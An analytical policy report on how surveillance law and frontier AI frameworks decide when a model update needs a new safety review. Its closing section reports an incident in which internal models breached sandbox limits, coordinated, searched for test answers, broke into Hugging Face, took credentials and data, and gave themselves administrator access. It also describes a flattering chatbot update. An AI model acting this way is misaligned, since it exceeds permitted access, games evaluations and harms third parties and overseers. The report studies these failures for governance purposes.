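| K5, a security robot | Situational awareness cameras | Addendum was appropriate, but safety information was missing |
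| StarChase, which attaches GPS trackers to moving vehicles | GPS tracking devices | Addendum was appropriate, but rules, safety and data-sharing details were missing |
| IDEMIA, a fingerprint app | Fingerprint scanners and portable devices | Addendum was appropriate, but details on keeping and accessing data were missing |
| An app that shows police records about a place when an officer points a phone at it | Portable devices | Same as for IDEMIA |

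The Legal Aid Society had complained that the tools the NYPD announced that April needed new policies. The inspector general agreed only about Digidog. This makes it hard to argue that the NYPD routinely disguised new technology as old, but the addenda for the other four tools were incomplete, so the public still learned too little about them. Using addenda also saved the NYPD time. It published them on 11 April 2023, the day it announced three of the tools. If it had proposed new policies that day instead, it would have had to wait until 10 July to use the tools.

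At a City Council hearing in December 2023, the NYPD argued that the Act did not require a separate policy "for each type of hardware that deploys a given surveillance technology". This is reasonable for a newer model of the same camera. The inspector general accepts that new hardware needs no new policy if the existing policy covers everything the hardware can do, but the camera policy didn't cover an arm or a gas sensor.

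A tool can also gain capabilities that its own policy doesn't cover. The NYPD had a policy for its drones, but a third audit (New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2024)) found that it omitted several of the fleet's capabilities, including autonomous flight, 3D mapping and an attachment for breaking windows.

### The 2025 amendments

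New York City Council's *Local Law No. 56* (2025) tightened the Act. It treats surveillance technologies as distinct "where they differ in function", and lists fixed cameras and cameras attached to autonomous robots as separate examples. A new and distinct technology needs its own policy. A technology with the same function as an existing one, but a different manufacturer or a substantially different form, needs only an update to an existing policy. Routine patches need neither, provided they don't materially change what the tool can do.

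The NYPD must also name each product in its policies, unless that would endanger people or an investigation. If a product appears in more than one policy, the NYPD must explain publicly why it isn't a distinct technology, which gives outsiders a written decision to challenge. A companion law, the New York City Council's *Local Law No. 54 of 2025*, requires the NYPD to report newly acquired and discontinued tools to the Department of Investigation every six months, so the inspector general no longer has to rely on press conferences to learn about them.

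The NYPD published revised policies on 4 February 2026, and its public list (NYPD's *POST Act*) now has 41 policies, up from 36. Four of the five additional policies cover tools that the NYPD moved out of older groups. The fifth covers Transaction Intercept, a technology that did go through public comment. One of the four, for tactical robots, now covers Digidog, almost five years after its first pilot ended. Another covers projectile GPS trackers, a description that fits StarChase, which the inspector general had been willing to leave under an addendum.

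The inspector general now counts the recommendation to stop grouping as implemented (New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2026)). But the NYPD's list shows no comment period for the four policies it separated from older groups, so Digidog appears to have got its own policy without the public consultation a new tool would get. The word "function" is also open to interpretation, since a robot with an arm and one without might both have the function of inspecting dangerous places.

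### How Canada treats modified systems

Canada's directive on automated decisions treats a large enough change as a new system. The Government of Canada's guide applies this to changes in a system's scope or functions that could affect a decision. Its examples include:

- upgrading what the system can analyse
- using it on a different group of clients
- using it to deliver another service, including at another department.

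Security patches, regular maintenance and moving an unchanged system to the cloud don't count. Retraining a model doesn't count either, unless it significantly affects how the system analyses cases.

A department that significantly modifies a system it developed after April 2020 must update the impact assessment. The same change to an older system brings that system under the directive for the first time. Departments therefore have more to gain from describing a change to an older system as maintenance, because they avoid all of the directive's requirements rather than just an update.

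This affects the argument about Chinook, which predates the cut-off. Moving Chinook to the cloud unchanged would not bring it into scope, but adding new ways to flag or analyse applications could. The department's visa triage models are a clearer case, because extending them from China and India to the rest of the world changed the group of clients, which is one of the guide's examples.

The guide doesn't specify which earlier version a department should compare a modified system with. Suppose a department retrains a model every year, and each new version decides 3% of cases differently from the last. The department could reasonably call each change minor. After ten years, the model might decide up to 30% of cases differently from the assessed version, or far fewer if some changes cancelled out, and the department would have to compare the two versions to find out.

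### Choosing the baseline

An example shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Suppose a rule requires a new review when the number of people a system covers, or the computing power behind it, increases fourfold. Some AI developers' rules for updated models use a multiple like this. Suppose also that each update multiplies the quantity by 1.5.

| Update | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the assessed baseline |
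|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 2 | 1.5 times | 2.25 times |
| 3 | 1.5 times | about 3.4 times |
| 4 | 1.5 times | about 5.1 times |

If the operator measures from the previous release, the rule never requires a review, even after ten updates have made the system about 58 times its original size. If the operator measures from the assessed baseline, the rule applies at the fourth update, because 1.5⁴ is about 5.1.

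More generally, if each update multiplies the quantity by *g* and the rule requires a review at a multiple of *T*, the review is due at update *n*, where *n* is the smallest whole number for which *gⁿ* is at least *T*. With updates of 10%, or *g* = 1.1, a fourfold rule requires a review at the fifteenth update. Smaller updates postpone the review but don't avoid it if the system keeps growing.

The baseline has to move after each full review. The version reviewed at the fourth update becomes the new baseline, and the next review is due at the eighth. If the rule always compared a system with its first version, every update from the fourth onwards would trigger a review, even if little had changed since the last review.

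A decision that an update needs no review should leave the baseline where it was. If an official could spend an hour on each update, record that decision, and have it count as an assessment, the baseline would move forward with every release and the fourfold rule would never apply.

Measuring from the assessed baseline takes more work. The operator has to keep the old version, or at least its test results, and use a measure that still means the same thing several years later. Some of the extra reviews will also find nothing. For example, a spam filter that handles five times as many emails is probably no more dangerous than before.

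The method also misses growth outside the system. Instead of making one system five times larger, an operator could launch four more of the same size under different names, and no single system would have grown. To catch this, the rule would have to count related systems together, as the US rule on cumulative actions did for construction projects.

A threshold set as a multiple also works poorly for changes in kind. Digidog's arm let the robot open doors but did not quadruple any measurable quantity. New York's test of function could catch that change at the first update, while a purely numerical rule might never catch it.

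## New model or update: where developers and frontier AI laws draw the line

AI developers update their models far more often than they launch new ones. An update can involve months of extra training, or just a few changed lines in the instructions the model receives before every conversation. Each time, the company has to decide whether the updated model needs the tests and public report that a new model would get. Rules on this try to define a "substantial modification", a change large enough to require a new review or report, but in practice the developer usually decides which changes qualify.

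In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card because it did not consider the model a "frontier" model. Eleven days later it shipped an update to GPT-4o that it expected to be subtle. After three days it began withdrawing the update because the model had started to flatter its users.

### OpenAI's testing scope

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which releases the company must test for dangerous capabilities. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI applies it to any "new or updated deployment" with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already deals with the risks. A Safeguards Report is the company's internal account of its protections for a deployment and how well they work. The framework gives four examples of what it covers:

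- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release outside the company
- any agentic system (one that carries out tasks by itself) that substantially advances the capability frontier, including significant agents that only staff use
- a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, releasing its weights or adding major features, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply
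- an incremental update or distilled model with an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability.

The example about deployment changes is included because a model can become more dangerous without new training. For instance, a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can no longer monitor users or block their access.

Testing a covered model can be quick. OpenAI first runs automated tests as a proxy for dangerous abilities and sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group. The group either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for a "deep dive", such as an expert attempt to misuse the model or a laboratory study. OpenAI says it relies on automated tests because it now releases models more often, in part due to advances in reasoning that can produce new capabilities with less training than before.

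The example about incremental updates is awkward to apply because OpenAI can only find out how much an update has increased a model's capability by testing it. The word "unexpectedly" is also a problem. Suppose engineers train an update to find software flaws and, as they expected, it becomes much better at finding them. An employee who checked this update against the four examples could conclude that it isn't covered, since the increase was expected. It should still be covered, because the framework's general test is only whether an update might reach a threshold.

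A footnote covers models derived from other models. A developer can distill a model by training a smaller one on its outputs, fine-tune it with extra training on a narrower set of examples, or quantize it by storing its numbers less precisely so that it costs less to run. If the original model was below the High threshold, OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for the derived one, unless there is reason to believe its capability has increased significantly. This exemption is reasonable for quantized models, which rarely gain abilities. It is less safe for fine-tuned ones, since developers often fine-tune a model to teach it a new skill. The exemption also matters less than it used to, because OpenAI has treated GPT-5 and its successors as High in biology and chemistry, so models derived from them don't qualify. For those models, OpenAI has to judge whether the existing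 safeguards still fit.

If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning internally, but its promise to publish results covers only "major deployments". Outsiders may therefore never learn that the group has ruled an update out of scope.

OpenAI may change this wording. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework and introducing safeguards earlier in development, so a new version may depend less on what OpenAI calls a release.

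### Rules based on computing power and time

Anthropic used to have a more numerical rule, which it has since dropped. Under the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. That meant either of two things:

- The model had at least four times the "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods.
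- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated.

If Anthropic trained a model with twice the computing power and methods 1.5 times as efficient, its effective compute would be three times as high, which is below the limit. With methods twice as efficient, it would be four times as high, and the model would need the assessment. Because Anthropic compared each model with the last one it had fully assessed, a series of small updates would eventually trigger an assessment, as in the earlier example of repeated 1.5-fold increases.

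Anthropic added the six-month limit because fine-tuning can improve a model considerably while using little computing power. It had no good way to measure those improvements, so it counted calendar time. An outsider could check the dates but not the effective compute, which Anthropic had to estimate from its own data.

Anthropic applied this rule to Claude Opus 4.1, which it released on 5 August 2025, 75 days after Claude Opus 4. In a published addendum to the Opus 4 system card, the company set out the rule and explained that the new model met neither condition, so it did not need a comprehensive assessment. Anthropic ran some of the tests anyway and kept the same level of safeguards.

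Google DeepMind started with a similar approach. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, it aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. By September 2025 it had switched to a descriptive test, under which it assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. This test could catch a dangerous new skill that took almost no extra compute to train, which a sixfold rule would miss. But engineers could more easily disagree about whether an improvement is "material" than about whether compute has grown sixfold.

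### "Substantially modified" in California

California's SB 53 gives the distinction between a new model and an update legal effect. Section 22757.12 of the state's *Business and Professions Code* requires developers to report on a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report covers basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card that contains this information counts as the report.

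The section gives no threshold for "substantially modified". Instead, a large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it determines whether a modification is big enough to require a report. Lawmakers had a reason not to set a fixed number, which could soon be out of date, as Anthropic's difficulty in measuring fine-tuning suggests. Publishing the criteria also lets outsiders compare companies and criticize weak rules.

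But a developer has little reason to make its own rule precise. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow the company's own framework. If a company promised a report whenever a model's score on a hacking test rose by 10 points, the attorney general could prove a breach by showing that the score rose by 12 and the company reported nothing. Had the company instead promised a report after any "meaningful change in risk", the attorney general would first have to argue about what that means. The law also prohibits materially false statements about compliance, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and an honest judgement under a vague rule would usually meet that standard.

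OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, is vague about how large an update has to be before OpenAI owes the public a report. OpenAI describes it as its framework under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, but the phrase "substantially modified" does not appear in it. Its main rules on updating reports apply to models subject to the EU AI Act. For other models, the closest it comes to such a rule is a statement that OpenAI may "from time to time" run lighter tests, for example when it releases an updated model. OpenAI could answer that it uses the EU rules everywhere, or that it publishes a system card with most releases anyway, but a California official would still struggle to find the state's reporting threshold in the framework.

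### One model from pre-training onwards in the EU

Under the EU's approach, it matters less whether a developer calls a model new. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as beginning with its large pre-training run, the main stage of training, in which it acquires its general abilities from a huge amount of data. They count everything the same provider later does to the model, before or after release, as part of its lifecycle.

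Suppose a company uses 4×10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training, to pre-train a model. It then uses another 4×10²⁵ FLOP to train the model to reason. This doubles the total and may make the model far more capable, but under EU law it is still the same model. The company could sell successive versions under different names without any of them counting as a new model.

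Calling a release an update doesn't get the provider out of a review. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP, the provider must continuously assess and reduce the model's risks, and this duty covers updates too. The guidelines call for more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions. The provider can still dispute whether a particular update requires thorough work or only a quick check.

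### The one-third test for other companies

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version, and so responsible for it, if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One indication of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, confirms that this threshold applies only to downstream companies, not the original provider.

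A company that doesn't know the original model's training compute, and can't estimate it, uses a substitute limit. The limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it doesn't. The Commission starts to regard a model as general-purpose at roughly 10²³ FLOP.

| What the modifying company knows | Limit (FLOP) | Used for the modification (FLOP) | Above the limit? |
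|---|---|---|---|
| The original took 6×10²⁵ | 2×10²⁵ | 1×10²⁵ | No |
| The original took 6×10²⁵ | 2×10²⁵ | 3×10²⁵ | Yes |
| Only that the original poses systemic risk | About 3.3×10²⁴ | 1×10²⁵ | Yes |

The same 1×10²⁵ job falls below the limit if the company knows how much computing power went into the original model, and above it if the company doesn't. An original developer that keeps this figure secret can therefore create extra duties for its customers. A company above the limit must notify the Commission and take on the duties for a systemic-risk model, including risk assessment. For less powerful models, the duties cover only the modification.

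Few companies will use close to a third of the original training compute to modify a model. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) multiplied by the amount of data. A modification normally leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so a third of the compute means about a third of the data. If the original developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, a company modifying the model would need about 5 trillion to reach the threshold. A bank that fine-tuned the model on a billion tokens of its own documents would use about one 15,000th of the original compute. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* also presents the high threshold as a way to spare most developers a regulatory burden.

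The one-third compute threshold is a reasonable compromise for most fine-tuning, but fine-tuning can change a model's risk with very little compute. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, and removed much of its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning on that scale falls far below the threshold. Because the threshold is only indicative, the Commission could still rely on its broader test of a significant change in systemic risk. But a company deciding for itself would probably check the threshold first, find that its change fell far below it, and stop there. The guidelines also aren't legally binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

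### When a report needs no update

Providers of systemic-risk models can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety part is by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025). Under the code, a provider gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable, and must update the report if something materially undermines that explanation.

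OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework follows this closely. The company will update a Model Report if further training materially changes the model's capabilities, if new uses or integrations materially increase the risk, or if a serious incident occurs. It also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. At that check, OpenAI considers an update unnecessary in any of three situations:

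- The model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the code.

The exception for a forthcoming model saves OpenAI from updating a report that would soon matter less. But it depends on a planned release date, which can slip. If OpenAI skipped an update in June because it expected a better model in July, and that model was delayed until October, people would have used the older one all summer with an outdated report. The framework doesn't cover this case, though OpenAI could write the update once it knew about the delay.

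The phrase "similarly safe or safer" has a specific meaning in the code. A provider compares the model with a safe reference model, normally one that has already gone through a full risk assessment with an acceptable result. For a given risk, such as help with cyberattacks, the new model qualifies if:

- the provider has found no materially different ways in which it could cause that harm
- it scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight tests, apart from negligible differences
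- the provider knows of no difference in design, behaviour, access or safeguards that would foreseeably increase the risk.

A cheaper, weaker version of an assessed model would easily pass the same tests, and the provider would learn very little from spending months repeating them. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu notes that such a model is also exempt from the code's requirement to publish summaries. The AI Office could then have more information about the model than the public does.

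The comparison is only as reliable as the lightweight tests. If the reference model already scores 98%, a much more capable model might score the same, because there is almost no room to score higher. OpenAI's models had begun to score near the maximum on its older tests for prohibited content, so it introduced harder ones. A provider that kept using the easy tests could truthfully report that two models scored the same, even if one was much more dangerous.

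### GPT-4 Turbo: who said no review was needed?

In November 2023, OpenAI launched GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 that could handle much longer documents. Major releases were supposed to go to the joint safety board with Microsoft, which had not reviewed the Bing test in India beforehand. A reasonable person could have seen GPT-4 Turbo as either a major release or a refinement of a model already on sale.

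In *The Optimist* (2025), the journalist Keach Hagey reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, that the legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the safety board. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, who was confused about where Altman had got that impression. The incident was among the complaints that reached OpenAI's directors before they briefly removed Altman that month.

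OpenAI has responded to those complaints in general terms. In March 2024 it announced that an outside law firm had investigated Altman's removal and found that the directors acted because they had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety or security. That finding, even if true, doesn't settle whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review. Altman may also have misunderstood a conversation with a lawyer, and nothing in Hagey's account suggests that the model itself was dangerous.

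The dispute was about who had said what. If OpenAI had required a short written determination, giving the reasons and naming who made it, Murati could have read it instead of asking around. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework a month later. Cases that are doubtful under the framework's own rules now go to the Safety Advisory Group, and OpenAI commits to keeping a record of the group's decisions.

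### GPT-4.1: "not a frontier model"

On 14 April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers and advertised large improvements over GPT-4o. The new model solved 55% of the problems in a widely used software engineering test, compared with 33% for GPT-4o, and could take in about a million tokens at once. OpenAI did not publish a system card with the release, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that none would follow because GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model".

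The day after launching GPT-4.1, OpenAI published its updated Preparedness Framework, in which it promised to publish findings for each frontier model release. OpenAI did not consider GPT-4.1 a frontier model, so by its own account the promise did not apply. A month later, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave a fuller defence. He argued that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was less intelligent than o3, a reasoning model released with a system card two days after GPT-4.1. He also said that GPT-4.1 performed about as well as GPT-4o on the company's standard safety tests.

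This is a good argument about the most severe risks. If o3 can't help a novice make a biological weapon, a weaker model probably can't either, and testing the strongest model first uses specialists efficiently. The argument is less convincing about everyday faults, because a model doesn't have to be the company's most capable to follow malicious instructions or give bad medical advice. TechCrunch reported that SplxAI, a security company, ran about 1,000 simulated cases and found that GPT-4.1 strayed off topic and allowed deliberate misuse more often than GPT-4o. SplxAI sells such testing, so it had some interest in finding problems, but a system card would have let readers compare its results with OpenAI's.

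The "frontier" label didn't reliably determine which OpenAI models got a system card. In February 2025, OpenAI published a card for GPT-4.5 whose first version also said that model was not a frontier model, though the company soon removed the sentence. OpenAI could therefore have published a card for GPT-4.1 without abandoning its definition of "frontier". If the word means close to the company's best model, most of its cheaper models won't qualify, however many people use them.

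In May 2025 OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and launched a web page with safety test results for its models, including this one. The public got some results after 30 days, but much less than a typical system card contains.

SB 53 would now apply a different test, because it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of how it ranks among the developer's models. OpenAI has not published a training compute figure for GPT-4.1. If the model exceeds that threshold, the law would require a report even though OpenAI had a more intelligent model; otherwise, it would not.

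### GPT-4o: an update that passed its review

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic. It praised poor ideas and, as OpenAI later acknowledged, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

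OpenAI explained the failure on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. It had combined several changes that each looked helpful alone, including an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and the combined changes weakened another signal that had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI had reviewed the update before launch. It ran its usual automated tests, checked for safety problems and tried the new version on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. The company released the update because the scores were good, a decision it later called wrong.

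The Preparedness Framework would not have stopped the update, even if OpenAI had treated it as a new model. The framework deals with severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that speed up AI research. An overly agreeable chatbot falls outside these categories, though it can do minor harm to many people and serious harm to a few, and OpenAI had around 500 million weekly users at the time.

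OpenAI promised to formally approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release even if the numerical results looked good. It said it would give more weight to expert testers, add tests for sycophancy, and invite some users to try updates early. Having learned that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch", it also promised to announce even subtle updates.

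These changes address the fault better than a rule about new models would. The testers had noticed something, but their doubts weren't enough to stop the launch. How well the promises work depends on whether managers will delay an update that users like, and OpenAI judges that for itself. Outsiders can check the announcements more easily.

### Would a full review of every update delay fixes?

A full review before OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions on 27 April would have left the flattering version in place for weeks. This delay is the best argument against treating every update like a new model. Restoring an earlier version is easier to justify, because the company has already reviewed it and seen it in use.

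An example with invented figures shows how delaying an update for review can cause more harm than the review prevents. Suppose an update would prevent 10,000 harmful conversations a day, and a full review takes 28 days. Waiting for the review would allow 280,000 harmful conversations. Suppose also that one update in 26 introduces a serious new fault, which causes a million harmful conversations a day for three days before the developer withdraws the update. A review that catches half of these faults would prevent, on average, 3 million × 1/26 × 1/2, or about 58,000 harmful conversations per update. The delay would therefore allow almost five times as many harmful conversations as the review would prevent.

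A two-day check would allow only 20,000 harmful conversations. Even if it caught one serious fault in five, it would prevent about 23,000, making it slightly better than no check.

The result changes if the developer can't undo the harm. Withdrawing an update after three days works for a chatbot on the company's own servers, but not for weights that anyone can download or for instructions that have already helped someone build a weapon. In such cases, a 28-day delay may be worthwhile.

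Delaying an update usually does less harm if the update isn't a fix. Most of the April update to GPT-4o was meant to make the model more pleasant and useful, and few people would have suffered if it had arrived in May. A rule could let developers ship urgent fixes quickly and make other updates wait. But almost any update fixes something, so a developer could avoid the wait by calling a package of new features a fix, even if it contained only one repair.

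### GPT-5.1 and the shorter review

OpenAI used an intermediate form of review for GPT-5.1, which came out about three months after GPT-5. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) calls the two models the next iteration of GPT-5 and refers readers to the GPT-5 card for most of the safeguards. It reports new results for prohibited content, resistance to "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and harmful requests that include images.

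The addendum also covers mental health and emotional reliance, which OpenAI had added to its standard pre-release tests the month before. The emotional reliance test looks for unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, a problem closely related to the flattery that the GPT-4o review had missed. OpenAI also took early measurements from real conversations during trials. It warned that these figures were very uncertain, because the trials were small and bad responses were rare, and said it would keep measuring after launch.

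OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on harassment and hateful language, and on sexual content. GPT-5.1 Instant beat the August 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant on every prohibited-content test, but did slightly worse than the October version on sexual content, violent content, mental health and emotional reliance. A comparison with only one of these versions would have hidden either the declines since October or the progress since August.

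The addendum gives much less detail on severe risks. OpenAI kept GPT-5's High rating in biology and chemistry, along with its safeguards. This was cautious, since a model that already has the safeguards for High capability doesn't need another test to justify them, although a new test might show whether it was approaching Critical. For cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, OpenAI tested near-final versions and concluded that the models had no plausible chance of reaching High. It reported this in one sentence without the scores, so readers could not tell whether GPT-5.1 was far below the threshold or just under it.

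## Research models and internal use

A developer can train, test and use a model internally for months before anyone has to decide whether its release is new or an update. Many review duties start only at release, which is practical because outsiders can check the release date, the developer has mostly stopped changing the model, and many people outside the developer are about to start using it. A developer that fully reviewed a half-trained model might have to discard the results after further training.

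But by then staff may already be using the model and giving it access to the company's code and internal messages, and some models are never released. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), at the testing organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that AI companies will be the first users of the most advanced systems, and wrote that governance of this internal use "appears absent". Fifteen months later, a research model that OpenAI never planned to release broke into another company's systems during a test.

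### How far the EU AI Act reaches

The EU AI Act doesn't apply to models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research and testing on systems and models before they go on the market. A model goes on the market when its developer first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU.

In *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), published on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, the legal commentator Zhang Ying argues that the Act's duties on testing, incident reporting and cybersecurity all assume a model is on the market, so they don't cover a powerful model that a company trains only for its own researchers. The European Commission can, on its own initiative, designate a model as posing systemic risk, but Zhang thinks lawyers could still dispute whether the duties cover tests that the company ran before any sale.

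The Commission's guidelines allow a broader reading because they define a model by its pre-training run. If the research model came from the same run as a chatbot the company already sells, it is arguably a version of a model on the market, and the provider's continuing duty to assess risks would cover it. This argument would not apply to a research model with its own pre-training run, even if that model was more dangerous.

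One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages at its start, exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. This implies that the duties could also apply when the internal use is essential to a product or service. A developer whose unreleased model writes much of the code for its chatbot might be in that position, while a developer that only tests the model would have a good defence.

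Zhang cites a report by the news outlet Euractiv that the labs' internal models may soon come under the EU's safety rules. The question became more pressing on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to investigate providers of general-purpose models and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

### Internal use in California, New York and Illinois

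California's SB 53 explicitly covers internal use. Its compute-based definition of a frontier model applies whether or not anyone outside the company has access. A large developer must explain in its safety framework how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The framework must also cover how the developer reviews its assessments when deciding whether to use a model "extensively" inside the company. The law doesn't define "extensively".

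The developer must then send the state's emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of these risks. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. If staff started using a model on 2 January, the agency might first read about it at the end of March. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so the public won't see them. SB 53 requires a public report only when a developer makes a model available to a third party, so a model used only inside the company doesn't need one.

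Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI applies risk assessments to models it has deployed externally, "and in some cases internally" for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. The framework doesn't specify which cases. It also leaves out other risks from internal use, such as an employee using an unreleased model to help design a pathogen.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, unless the use was for training or testing. Lawmakers later rewrote the act to follow California's law closely, including by tying public reports to a model's release to others.

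Illinois's 2026 law lists development among the activities it covers, but Zhang notes that the main disclosure duties in both California and Illinois still arise when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model. Both states' laws cover earlier stages indirectly, California's through internal-use assessments and Illinois's through annual outside audits.

### "Deployed only internally"

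Developers' frameworks have gradually started to cover use by their staff. The testing rule in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework extends to significant agents "deployed only internally". The word "deployed" narrows the rule, because a model being tested inside a research cluster isn't deployed in the ordinary sense, even if thousands of copies are running.

The framework also requires protections against misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions, in any "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI gives no number for "large-scale". It could mean 3,000 employees who each ask a model a few questions a day, or one research team running a huge number of agents, as OpenAI did when it put 10,000 to work on a single mathematics problem. The second case involves far fewer people but probably gives the model many more chances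 to act unobserved. Critics had already accused OpenAI of skipping these protections for an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its thresholds for speeding up AI research. In 2026, Anthropic held a 24-hour review before it gave staff wide access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and wrote in the system card that it had not held such a review before. Both companies were responding to the risk that a very capable model on their own networks might alter code or interfere with the training of its successors.

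Companies have also differed in whether outside testing comes before internal use. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked developers whether outside testers had finished their work before broad internal deployment. One company said they had finished some tests, including those for scheming and cyberattacks, but not all. Another said the outside tests came afterwards. Outside testers could still influence the second company's release, but its staff were using the model widely before any outside results were complete.

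### The Hugging Face incident

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began training several models that it did not intend to release. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) calls one of them Internal Model 1 (IM1). IM1 was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that summer. In July, OpenAI gave both models an extremely difficult test of hacking ability. It reduced their safeguards because refusals would have made that ability hard to measure.

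The models were supposed to have no internet access, but many copies of IM1 got online and began working together. They searched for the test's answers instead of solving it. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran code on dozens of its servers, and obtained limited private data and credentials for its messaging platform. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol put some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Other agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI (2026) also found that the models used four accounts belonging to other people on other services. It reported no effect on its customers' data.

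Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI's security team noticed unusual activity on its systems on 19 July, linked it to the intrusion the next day, and announced the link on 21 July.

IM1 had no release date, so a review tied to release would never have come due. GPT-5.6 Sol had a published system card, but that didn't help because OpenAI had switched off many of the released version's safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a later simulation in which Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to get into off-limits systems in 56% of tests. A review of a model with its safeguards shows little about how the model behaves without them.

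The July test was a form of review, since OpenAI ran it to find out what the models could do and what safeguards they would need. This makes the framework's strictest rule somewhat circular. OpenAI requires safeguards during development only once a model reaches Critical, but someone has to test the model to learn that it has, and that test may be the most dangerous thing anyone has done with it so far.

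OpenAI had monitoring software that scanned the models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, and used it on much of its staff's coding work and many training runs, but not on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This estimate is plausible but may be generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors with knowledge of this incident.

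In late May, an internal team had already seen an agent leaving messages for other agents and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't understand how serious this was. OpenAI repaired the affected service and restarted the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that another internal model, from the same family as the forthcoming Astra, gave itself administrator access in a separate test.

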